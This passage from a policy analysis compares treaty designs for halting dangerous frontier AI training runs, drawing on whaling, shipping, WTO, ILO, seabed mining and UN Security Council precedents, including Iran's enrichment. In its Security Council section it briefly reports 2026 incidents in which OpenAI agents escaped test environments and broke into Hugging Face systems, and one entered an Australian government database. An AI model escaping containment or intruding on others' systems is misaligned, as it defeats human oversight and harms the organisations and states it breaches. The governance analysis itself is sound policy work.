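The moratorium was still a partial success. Two of the four objectors withdrew their objections. Of the other two, Russia stopped whaling for good and the other stopped for some years. Earlier opt-outs had left a catch limit that restrained almost no one. In 1958 the Commission kept the Antarctic limit at 14,500 "blue-whale units", and the countries with Antarctic whaling fleets (Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Soviet Union) all objected. The limit came into force for the other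 members in January 1959, according to a treaty text published by the FCDO (1959), Britain's foreign ministry.

An AI halt with an opt-out could easily fail as the 1958 whaling limit did, because so few countries host frontier developers. The whaling moratorium did better mainly because a much stronger economy was willing to threaten the objectors. If the developer were American, some other government would have to pressure Washington, and few have comparable leverage. The whaling states also had three years to wind down their fleets before the first closed season. Nor could the Commission single anyone out, because Article V forbids it to allocate quotas to a particular factory ship or group of ships. By contrast, a trigger finding against one model would affect one company in one country, which would give that country's government a stronger motive to object.

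### The shipping dispute of 2025 and 2026

Opponents of a measure may not need to opt out if they can block its adoption. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for ships, which combined a standard for cleaner fuel with charges on ships that missed it. The drafters expected tacit acceptance. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, explains that the text contained fixed dates starting just after the 16 months would have ended.

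When governments met that October to adopt the framework, the United States asked them to switch to explicit acceptance, under which two-thirds of the parties would have to confirm in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia considered the slower process appropriate for such a divisive measure, and that the Americans accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Supporters answered that the agency had used tacit acceptance for over fifty years and that nobody had questioned its use for this framework until that week. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

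The American position was self-serving but had some merit. States had agreed to tacit acceptance for technical rules, and several believed that a scheme for collecting large sums of money went beyond MARPOL's purpose, though IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use the treaty this way if they chose. A government could make the same complaint if a treaty body halted a project worth billions through a procedure meant for updating test methods.

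Governments never voted on the acceptance procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026). Even tacit acceptance might not have saved the framework. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register ships with 46.5% of the world's deadweight tonnage, so the three could almost block an amendment by themselves. (MARPOL counts gross tonnage, of which their share is slightly different.) If an AI treaty weighted objections by computing power, the United States could probably block any decision alone.

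In the spring of 2026, IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) announced that members planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that a working group then failed to agree on a text, and that the IMO gave that day to its regular committee instead. The United States led the opposition, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cited a report that an American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan.

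The meeting ended with a three-page outline. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline drops the two tiers of emission targets for now and may let companies invest in green projects instead of paying into a fund. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, stressed that it was "not agreed text". *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported that the rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would first have to comply in 2030. Talks resume in April 2027, and the rules could be adopted that autumn at the earliest.

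So the opt-out period for the framework has never begun. A halt that needed a fresh vote of governments after a model had crossed the line would be open to the same tactics. With an activated duty, governments would have voted years earlier, before anyone knew whose model the duty would stop.

### A run that ends before the halt begins

Developers seldom publish how long they train their models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both from 2023 or earlier, each trained for about 100 days. It also found that the training time of notable models had grown by about 20% a year since 2010. At that rate, 100 days in 2023 would grow to roughly 170 days in 2026. The trend may not hold for the largest models, so both lengths are worth considering.

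Suppose a developer starts a 100-day training run on 1 March 2027, due to finish on 8 June. On 9 April, day 40, the international body finds that the model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and it notifies all parties the same day. Under the 72-hour deadline in the previous section's invented clause, training would stop by 12 April, with 57 days left.

Under the whaling rule, the finding would bind on 8 July, a month after the run ends. Aviation's three months would end a day later. If any government objected, the whaling date would move to 6 October and possibly to 5 November. The psychotropics convention's 180 days would also end on 6 October. The finding would not bind until April 2028 under the health rule, August 2028 under MARPOL, and October 2028 at the earliest under SOLAS. All of these waiting periods would outlast the run, even if the host state did not object.

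A halt shortens a training run only if the waiting period after the finding ends before the run does. With a 90-day wait and a 100-day run, the body would have to make its finding within the first ten days, when the model would probably not yet have the capability.

A 170-day run would last until 17 August. The whaling rule and aviation's three-month period would then both stop it nearly six weeks before it finished. Under the whaling rule, though, a single objection, even from a country with no AI industry, would postpone the duty until after the run. The drug, health and shipping periods would still be too long to stop it.

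A late halt could still have some use. Developers usually train a model further after the main run, for instance to make it better at long tasks. A duty that began in July could forbid this further training, though it could not undo what the model had learned by June.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older treaties, because their waiting times apply mostly to general rules, and shipowners and airlines need months to refit ships or retrain crews. A developer can stop a training run in minutes, so the remaining reason for a long wait is largely political: governments want time to decide whether they can accept the result.

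### Shorter waits and narrower exits

One remedy is to make the finding bind immediately and let governments dispute it afterwards. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 provides a precedent. While the Commission on Narcotic Drugs is still considering a new substance, it can require the parties to apply the strictest ordinary controls provisionally. Its final decision binds each party on the day the notice arrives, with no opt-out. MIRI's earlier draft treaty similarly lets the Director-General lower computing limits for thirty days without the council's approval.

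Provisional effect suits AI training fairly well because developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains. If the finding proved mistaken after thirty days, the developer could continue from the last copy. It would have lost a month and paid for idle chips. That could be expensive, but the developer could recover from it, whereas a released capability can't be recalled. However, provisional effect only removes the wait before a finding binds, and doesn't by itself prevent a state from objecting. If the host state may still object at the end of the thirty days, the developer can restart on day 31. If an objection suspends the duty at once, provisional effect achieves nothing.

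Negotiators could therefore deny the opt-out to states that host frontier developers. They would need to define these states by, for example, the number of advanced chips on their territory, because a list of named states would be out of date once a developer moved its work to, say, the Gulf. There is legal precedent for this, since adjustments under the Montreal Protocol already bind all parties without an opt-out. But these states can refuse to join the treaty, and the United States rejected the health amendments, which suggests that at least one of them might. A treaty that bound the United States and China subject to an opt-out would probably be more useful than a stricter one that neither had joined.

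The psychotropics convention suggests a compromise in which an objecting state keeps some duties. The state might let the training run continue but have to keep inspectors on site, guard the finished model against theft, and forbid its release or export. A developer that could not sell the model would have less reason to finish it. These minimum duties would give little protection against a model that is dangerous even when used only inside the company, such as one that can carry out AI research without human help. Covering that capability would require adding a ban on internal use, which would make the minimum duties nearly as hard to accept as the halt.

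Another possibility is to apply the opt-out to the list of capabilities but not to the findings. States would have, say, 180 days to object when the body proposed adding a capability to the list. If a state did not object in that time, any finding on that capability would bind it within 72 hours. Governments would decide while the question was still abstract, and the slow part of the procedure would be over before the training run began. However, a host state might object to every addition as a precaution, and a new danger would go uncovered for at least six months. This seems the most promising of the four remedies because it keeps a real opt-out without letting it delay the halt.

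### Withdrawal as the last opt-out

A state without a right to object can still leave the treaty, but a halt binds it until its notice period ends. Finke based the recommended notice period of four months on how fast a country outside the agreement could build a data centre once it had the chips. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, and Finke used the shorter time.

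Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that the political scientists Koremenos and Nau studied. The four-month figure depends on construction times staying as they are and on members being unable to foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up. A longer notice period would be safe with good chip monitoring. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

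The calculation protects members from outsiders, but a member could also escape a halt by withdrawing. In the example above, the host state could give notice to withdraw on 9 April 2027 and obey the order on 12 April. It would no longer be bound from 9 August, and the developer could finish the remaining 57 days of training by 4 October. For a government willing to leave, the binding halt would delay training by about four months.

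The whaling convention makes a quick exit harder by allowing only one departure date a year. A government must give notice by 1 January to leave on 30 June. If it decided to leave on 9 April 2027, it would have to wait until 30 June 2028. Other members have a month after receiving the notice to announce that they will leave on the same day. In an AI treaty, such a rule would reassure governments that a rival could not get a head start by leaving first, but it could also lead all the members to leave at once.

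Notice periods also need careful wording. In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to wait only that one remaining day, and governments still disagree over whether it ever validly left. A sentence in the treaty requiring any new notice to run for the full three months would have prevented the dispute.

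A stronger safeguard would keep a departing state bound by any halt already in force. Under a comparable rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, withdrawal takes 12 months, and a state in an armed conflict at the end of that time stays bound until the conflict is over. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

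## Legal designs between an order and advice

If a treaty is too hard to escape, the states that host frontier developers may never join it. Governments that would refuse a binding order to stop training might still accept a design that gives an international body's advice some legal effect without making it binding.

As in the earlier example, a 100-day training run is due to finish on 8 June 2027, and the same finding about biological weapons comes on 9 April. This time, under the treaty, the finding triggers something weaker than an unconditional duty to stop.

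### Degrees of hardness

Lawyers often call binding rules "hard law" and everything else "soft law". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaced that pair with three scales. Obligation is how firmly a rule legally binds a state. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority states have given to someone else, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply it. A treaty can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories explicitly denied it legal force.

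A vague word such as "dangerous" gives an agency more power only if the agency interprets it. Abbott and colleagues point out that in most areas of international relations, states themselves interpret the vague rules that govern their conduct, so vagueness leaves them free to decide what the rules require.

None of the three scales measures how much a rule demands or whether anyone obeys it. A duty to send a letter by Friday can rank as high on all three as a duty to close a factory. Negotiators can therefore let the host state decide whether to stop training, but strictly require it to answer the finding, study it or show it to parliament.

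### Advice that binds unless everyone rejects it

When one government accuses another of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel, usually of three experts, hears the case. Under Article 19 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a panel that finds a breach "shall recommend" that the losing government bring the offending measure into line with the rules. The recommendation takes effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat, adopts the panel's report.

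Before 1995, adopting a GATT panel report required consensus, so the losing party could block it. Under Article 16 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, members must now adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or they decide by consensus to reject it. METI, Japan's trade ministry, calls this the "negative consensus method". Rejection would need the winning party's agreement, since that party is also a member. Members with objections must submit written reasons ten days before the meeting, but this does not prevent adoption.

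In an AI treaty, the same rule would make an expert panel's finding binding unless every government, including those most afraid of the model, agreed to reject it. Governments would formally keep the power to reject findings, which may make the design easier to defend domestically, but they would have delegated nearly all of the decision to the experts.

The WTO's timetable is far too slow to stop the run. Members must have at least 20 days to consider a report, so they could adopt the finding of 9 April between 29 April and 8 June, the day the run finishes. The losing member may then have a "reasonable period" to comply. If an arbitrator sets that period, the guideline is a maximum of 15 months.

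Reverse consensus also protects only some steps of the process. If the loser appeals, members cannot consider the panel's report until the appeal is over. Appointing appeal judges requires ordinary consensus, which the United States has blocked. According to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), a record from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the WTO has not guaranteed its members a binding two-stage process since 11 December 2019.

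On 30 January 2026, for example, a WTO panel ruled that bonus tax credits for domestic content under the US Inflation Reduction Act broke trade rules (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. On 24 February, it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seven vacancies, for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. At the end of 2023 there were 26 of them, including the EU and China but not the United States (*Appeals after the Appellate Body*).

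A host state could defeat an AI halt in the same way. To prevent this, negotiators could leave out appeals, or keep the halt in force during an appeal and make sure no single government can block the appointment of judges.

### Duties to answer, to consider and to submit

Under a "comply or explain" rule, a state may refuse advice but must give its reasons by a deadline. The European Banking Authority (EBA) uses this rule for its guidelines to national bank supervisors. *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European Supervisory Authorities*, from Finland's financial supervisor (FIN-FSA), explains that the duty to answer comes directly from EU regulations. That duty is therefore legally binding, although the guidelines themselves are not. Each supervisor has two months to confirm that it complies or intends to comply, or to explain why not. Under the reporting rules in EBA (2018), a supervisor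 that does not answer counts as non-compliant.

A two-month deadline counted from 9 April would fall on 9 June, the day after the run finishes. The EBA's two months also begin only once it has published a guideline in all the EU's official languages. An AI treaty could set a five-day deadline, since a government following a frontier training run should already have people who can assess the finding.

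A state can weaken this design by answering that it "intends to comply" without setting a date. Greece's central bank gives that answer in the EBA's *Compliance Table Guidelines on remuneration of sales staff*, promising to comply once the necessary legislation or regulation is complete. The guidelines applied from 13 January 2018, but a version of the table with an Irish entry from February 2019 still gives no date for Greece. A state hosting a training run could likewise say that it intends to halt the run once parliament passes a law. The treaty should therefore require the state either to provide evidence that the run has stopped or to give reasons why it has not. Even bad reasons have some value if published, because outside scientists can test a government's claim that the model lacks the capability.

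A duty of due regard requires more thought from the state but sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) described this duty in its 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a case Australia brought against Japan over its scientific whaling. The International Whaling Commission had passed resolutions asking members to consider whether their research could avoid killing whales. Japan accepted that it had to give the resolutions due consideration but stressed that they were not binding. The court agreed that the resolutions did not require members to use non-lethal methods whenever these were available. It also held that members have a duty to cooperate with the Commission and its Scientific Committee, and so "should give due regard" to recommendations to assess the alternatives.

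The judges then looked for proof that Japan had done so. Japan produced a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997 and an unpublished paper from 2007 about an earlier whaling programme. The ICJ found "little analysis" in either and no evidence of any feasibility study. This counted against Japan, which lost the case on wider grounds.

By analogy, the host state in the AI example would have to examine the Agency's evidence, consider alternatives such as removing dangerous biological data from the rest of the training, and record its reasoning. It could then lawfully let the run continue. The ICJ inferred the duty from the whaling convention's scheme of cooperation, so an AI treaty would do better to state it explicitly.

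How much regard is due remains open to argument. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* (2014) took the stricter view that lethal methods must be indispensable to the research. Gogarty and Lawrence, in *The ICJ Whaling Case*, objected that the judgment lets states define the scope of their own obligations. Their criticism has force, because the court tested whether Japan's programme was reasonable in relation to objectives Japan had chosen. The duty is also hard to enforce in time, since Australia waited nearly four years for its judgment.

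The International Labour Organization (ILO) uses a duty of submission, which requires a government to submit advice to whichever domestic body has the power to act on it. Under Article 19 of the ILO Constitution (ILO, 2015), members must bring each new labour Recommendation before the competent authority, usually parliament, "for the enactment of legislation or other action". They must do so within a year of the end of the conference session, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances, and then report what they did. If a government fails to submit the text, any other member can refer the matter to the ILO's Governing Body.

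Parliament may still refuse consent, even to a Convention, the ILO's stronger kind of text. If it does, the rules printed by the International Labour Office provide that "no further obligation shall rest upon the Member" apart from reporting on its law and practice. A government may also submit a text and advise parliament to reject it.

This design addresses the case where a minister has received a finding but has no domestic power to stop a run, and it prevents a government from quietly setting the finding aside. But few parliaments could pass a law in the 60 days that remain on 9 April, and the ILO's one-year limit would expire long after the run had ended. Submission would work much better if a regulator already had the power to close a data centre, because the treaty could then name the regulator as the competent authority and give the government 24 hours to hand over the finding.

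### Orders that lapse, and advice that others back up

A provisional order takes effect at once but ends unless a larger or more political body confirms it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, has a similar arrangement. According to *Towards the Abyss*, a report on deep-sea mining, the Authority's Council can issue emergency orders suspending operations "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". The Council does not sit all year, so the Authority's exploration rules let its Secretary-General take temporary measures first. These last until the Council decides, for up to 90 days.

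The crucial design choice is what happens if the confirming body does nothing. The Council of the International Seabed Authority (2013) amended its rules on mineral exploration and applied the new text provisionally from the day of adoption, pending approval by the Assembly of all members. The decision set no expiry date, so delay in the Assembly left the rules in force. When an order has an expiry date, delay ends it. MIRI's thirty-day power over computing limits works this way, as did a power the EU gave its financial supervisory authorities in 2010 to ban some financial activities temporarily. A ban expired after three months unless the authority renewed it.

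States may be more willing to let one official stop a training run if the halt expires automatically. But a host state can then let training resume without persuading anyone that the model is safe, as long as it keeps the council from reaching a decision before the order expires.

Another design leaves the host state free to continue a training run but attaches penalties to doing so. Other states agree in advance to stop selling chips to the host, or to keep the model out of their markets, if the Agency advises a halt and the run continues. The American fishing sanctions against whaling states worked roughly this way. Financial blacklists and suspensions of wildlife trade also attach such consequences to advisory findings.

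A state is generally free to refuse to sell something, but it may have promised otherwise. WTO rules restrict export bans but include a security exception, which governments interpret very differently. Parties to an AI treaty could agree not to bring trade complaints against one another over such bans, though a state outside the treaty could still complain.

Only this design can put pressure on a state that never joined. But the developer in the example already has its chips, so it could finish the model on 8 June and face the penalties only when it wanted to sell that model or train the next one. The threat would be weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. Governments that control the penalties can also choose not to impose them, as President Clinton chose not to with Norway.

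### One finding under six designs

Most of the deadlines in the precedents would expire only after the training run had ended. The table therefore shows what would happen after the finding of 9 April under each design if negotiators shortened those deadlines to fit AI training.

| Design | Who must do what, and by when | What a reluctant host state can lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse consensus | All parties meet by 16 April. Unless they agree unanimously to reject the finding, the host must stop the run by 19 April. | Argue against the finding at the meeting, but not block it alone |
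| Comply or explain | The host must prove by 14 April that the run has stopped, or publish its reasons for refusing. | Publish its reasons and let the run finish |
| Due regard | The host must study the evidence and the alternatives promptly and keep a record. There is no fixed date. | Let the run finish after a genuine assessment |
| Duty of submission | The government must put the finding before parliament by 16 April, then report the outcome. | Advise parliament to reject the finding, or to leave it alone |
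| Provisional order | The host must stop the run by 12 April. The order lapses on 9 May unless the council confirms it. | Lobby against confirmation, then let training restart if the order lapses |
| Consequences agreed in advance | If the run continues, other parties must stop chip sales and close their markets from 16 April. The host has no duty to stop. | Accept the losses and let the run finish |

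Only reverse consensus and the provisional order oblige an unwilling host to stop the run before 8 June. If the provisional order lapsed, the developer would have lost 27 days and could finish on 5 July.

Negotiators could also combine the designs. A provisional order that stayed in force unless every party agreed to lift it would stop the run by 12 April and keep it stopped. This would in substance be a binding decision, and a government that had refused to accept binding decisions would probably recognize it as one. A comply-or-explain rule would be easier to combine with consequences agreed in advance. The host would have five days to give its reasons, and the other parties would have two days to study them before the chip sales stopped.

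### More members and earlier warnings, but slower halts

Softer designs may attract more states. Abbott and colleagues observe that governments often use them when they disagree about the rules and guard their sovereignty. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. A government that would never let foreign officials close its leading laboratory might promise to answer their questions within five days. But a softer design can still fail to win support, as it did when the United States rejected the 2024 health amendments.

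A body that only advises can also speak sooner. A body whose finding would stop a project worth billions needs evidence that can survive a determined legal attack, and it has to hear the other side. WTO panels normally have six months to report and aim for three in urgent cases, so even the urgent procedure could take most of a 100-day training run. An adviser could warn on day 20, when tests suggest that the model is gaining the capability but it has not yet shown it reliably. This advantage shrinks as the consequences of the advice grow, because experts who know that their advice will cut a country off from chips will probably become as cautious as judges.

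The main objection to these designs is that they allow delay. A host state can comply with the treaty by explaining its refusal on the last permitted day, or by sending the finding to a parliamentary committee, while the training continues. Ambiguity makes the delay worse, because governments can disagree, in good faith or bad, about whether an assessment was "genuine", and no court is likely to settle the matter before the run ends.

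Soft designs can harden later, as their supporters might point out. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and the much more precise Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Abbott and colleagues note that the whaling regime, by contrast, stayed at about the same level of legalisation. A treaty could also harden too late, for example in 2029 when the training run it needed to stop had finished in 2027.

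A duty to explain or to submit may be enough for a host government that is willing to act but faces resistance at home, because it gives ministers a deadline and a reason to act. An unwilling government could satisfy either duty and still let the training run finish. It would be more likely to stop the run if other states controlled something it needed. A treaty could therefore require an explanation at the first warning signs, when the evidence is thin and there is still time to argue, and reserve the provisional order for a model that has clearly shown the capability.

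## Security Council orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter

All the designs so far depend on a new treaty, but the UN Security Council already has the power to order a halt. Its order would bind all 193 UN members, including any that opposed it.

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it respond to a threat to peace with decisions that bind every UN member.

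### From a threat to a duty

Suppose the same finding about biological weapons comes on 9 April 2027, with the run due to finish on 8 June, but there is no treaty on AI. The finding has no legal effect of its own, but any UN member or the Secretary-General could bring it to the Council.

Under Article 39, the Council would first have to determine that there was a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It could then make recommendations or decide on measures. A finding of a threat therefore doesn't oblige anyone to do anything until the Council decides on measures.

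Article 40 allows the Council to call for "provisional measures", which are temporary steps to keep a situation from getting worse while the Council considers what else to do. (International courts use the same term for their own interim orders.) These measures do not prejudice anyone's rights or claims, so the host state could stop a training run without conceding that the model was dangerous.

Article 41 covers longer-term measures short of armed force. Its examples include cutting off trade, transport and communications, but not stopping AI training. However, the Charter introduces these examples with "may include", and in the *Tadić* case of 1995 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal relied on that wording to hold that the Council could create a criminal court under Article 41. By the same reasoning, the Council could probably order a state to halt a training run, or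 forbid all states to sell chips to the developer.

Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, which is why its orders are binding. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members must act or only some. An order to the host state alone would stop a training run there, while an order to every member would also prevent the developer from moving it abroad.

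Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty. Libya tested this rule in 1992, when the Council ordered it to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that a treaty on aviation sabotage entitled it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice refused to protect the right Libya claimed while the case was pending, because the Council's order appeared to take priority. A foreign investor in a halted data centre could expect a similar answer if it relied on an investment treaty.

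The host state might also object that training on its own territory is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in such matters, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. There is no opt-out period, and the Charter has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the UN, but it returned the next year, and the organisation treated its absence as a break in cooperation.

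### Telling an order from an exhortation

The Council also often gives advice, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice explained how to tell advice from binding decisions in its advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had stayed in Namibia after the General Assembly ended its mandate to govern the territory. In resolution 276 of January 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings with its government that were inconsistent with that declaration. The Council had not mentioned Chapter VII, and "calls upon" sounds like advice.

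The court nevertheless held that the resolution bound UN members. It found nothing in the Charter that limits Article 25 to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Whether the Council has used its power to bind depends on the wording of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help show its legal effect. The judges voted eleven to four that UN members had the resulting duties. Britain still maintained that the Council needed to find a threat under Article 39 before it could bind states generally.

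Diplomats now usually avoid the problem by writing "acting under Chapter VII" in the preamble and "decides that all States shall" in the paragraphs they intend to be binding. A resolution on AI would easily pass the test if the Council "decides" that the host state "shall" stop a run within 72 hours, but would almost certainly fail it if the Council "calls upon" governments to show restraint in training.

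It would be hard to tell whether a resolution was binding if it found a threat to peace, cited Chapter VII and then "called upon" the host state to halt training. Under the Namibia test, lawyers would consult the record of the debate. A government that wanted to keep the halt voluntary would therefore have good reason to say so in its speech before the vote.

### Could AI training be a threat to peace?

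The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to much more than military threats. In 2014 it determined in resolution 2177 that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, so a danger can qualify without a hostile government behind it. But the Council only called on states to help and to lift travel restrictions. It did not order them to do so, which makes the resolution a precedent only for finding that a threat exists.

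The Council could most easily find that AI threatens peace by citing the risk of biological weapons. It has affirmed for decades that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace, and a model that can guide an amateur in making a biological weapon spreads the ability to make one. The Council also ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium when Iran had no bomb, which weakens the objection that training by itself releases nothing and that the danger begins when someone steals or publishes the model.

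A finding against a model that can carry out AI research without human help would be harder to justify, because the feared harm is several steps away and experts disagree about how likely each step is. The incidents of 2026 have made the cross-border part of the argument more concrete. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. An agent built by a company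 in one state had thus intruded on another state's government, though the agents in both incidents had already been trained.

France has argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons more accessible, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, went further in September 2026, when he considered any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability to be "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

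The Council has not settled how Article 39 applies to AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* described the implications of AI for findings under that article as "underdeveloped" and urged members to clarify them. It also recommended regular briefings on AI, because a new subsidiary body would need a consensus that the permanent members do not have. The Council's legal discretion is wide enough to cover a dangerous training run if its members are willing to use it.

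### Orders to pass laws

The Council can impose general rules on all states as well as order an end to a single activity. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373. It decided that all states must make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them safe haven. These duties have no end date, and many came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified. In other paragraphs, the Council only "calls upon" states to act, for instance to exchange information and join the relevant conventions.

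In April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network that sold nuclear technology, the Security Council adopted resolution 1540. It ordered every state to pass and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control related materials, a term that covers technology on their national control lists. If a government listed the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers a developer would need to copy it), resolution 1540 would arguably oblige it to guard them, which would help prevent theft but would not stop the training.

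Several governments objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. Before the vote on resolution 1540, India warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan thought a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was poorly suited to writing weapons rules for everyone else, although it then voted in favour. Lawyers similarly argued that Chapter VII is for emergencies with a particular cause and a foreseeable end, and that a permanent rule for all states needs a treaty that each can accept or refuse.

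The Charter's text gives this objection only modest support, because Article 39 does not require a threat to be local or short. The lawyer Stefan Talmon argued in 2005 that the Council may legislate if the duties are proportionate to the threat and reflect the general will of states. Governments have mostly accepted resolutions 1373 and 1540 in practice. Every UN member filed at least one report on resolution 1373, and in 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the resolution 1540 monitoring committee by ten years.

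A resolution of this kind could help put the necessary domestic law in place long before anyone made a trigger finding. The Council could order every state to give a regulator the power to stop a training run within 72 hours. Parliaments would still have to pass the laws, although the American president can carry out some Council measures under the UN Participation Act. Pakistan's objection would be at least as strong here, because permanent members host most of the frontier developers and would be writing rules for countries that have none.

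Council members now struggle to agree even on advice about technology. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members prepared a statement for the 25th anniversary of the September 2001 attacks only after tense talks, partly over its wording on new technology.

### Iran's enrichment, 2003 to 2026

Iran's uranium enrichment programme is the closest precedent for a halt that was first advised and later ordered. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5% and bombs need about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both.

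In 2002, Iranian exiles revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment site at Natanz. In September 2003, the 35-government Board that oversees the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its nuclear inspectors called on Iran to suspend enrichment. In October, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would do so voluntarily. It stopped running centrifuges but kept making parts for them while the two sides argued over what the promise covered. In the Paris Agreement of November 2004, Iran accepted a broader suspension, and the three governments recognised that the suspension was "not a legal obligation".

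Iran had other reasons to stop in 2003. American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq, the Board could have sent Iran's case to the Security Council, and the Europeans were offering trade and technology. Iran also gave up little by stopping, since its engineers were still testing small numbers of centrifuges.

The European offer of August 2005 disappointed Iran, and that month Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. Iran had announced the restart two days before a more confrontational president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, took office, so the change of president can't be the whole explanation. In September the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Council and again asked for the suspension. Iran resumed enrichment the same month.

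The Council then made the suspension compulsory. In resolution 1696 of 31 July 2006, it demanded under Article 40 that Iran suspend all enrichment, including research, within a month. Iran refused. In resolution 1737 of 23 December, the Council decided under Article 41 that Iran "shall" suspend enrichment, and it ordered all states to withhold nuclear and missile supplies and freeze certain assets. Iran had to suspend much the same activities as in 2004, but refusing now breached the Charter.

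Iran called the orders illegal and pointed to its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed further sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Iran had run a cascade of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The orders did change how some other states acted. In 2010, for instance, Russia cancelled a sale of air defence missiles to Iran, citing that year's resolution.

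Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment only when negotiators stopped demanding that it end enrichment entirely. In November 2013 it agreed to freeze its most sensitive work, and the deal of July 2015 allowed it to enrich uranium to 3.67% with 5,060 centrifuges and keep up to 300 kilograms of it. By then, American and European sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by more than half. Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, who promised to end the dispute, and the United States had accepted in secret talks that Iran could keep some enrichment. UN sanctions contributed to the pressure on Iran, but the most damaging measures, on oil and banking, went beyond anything the Council had required.

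The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, and its earlier order that Iran suspend enrichment lapsed in January 2016. In 2010 the Council had decided that Iran "shall not" carry out activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, but the new resolution "called upon" Iran not to. The United States objected when Iran later tested missiles, but Iran could plausibly answer that it had broken no binding rule.

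Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 anyway and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

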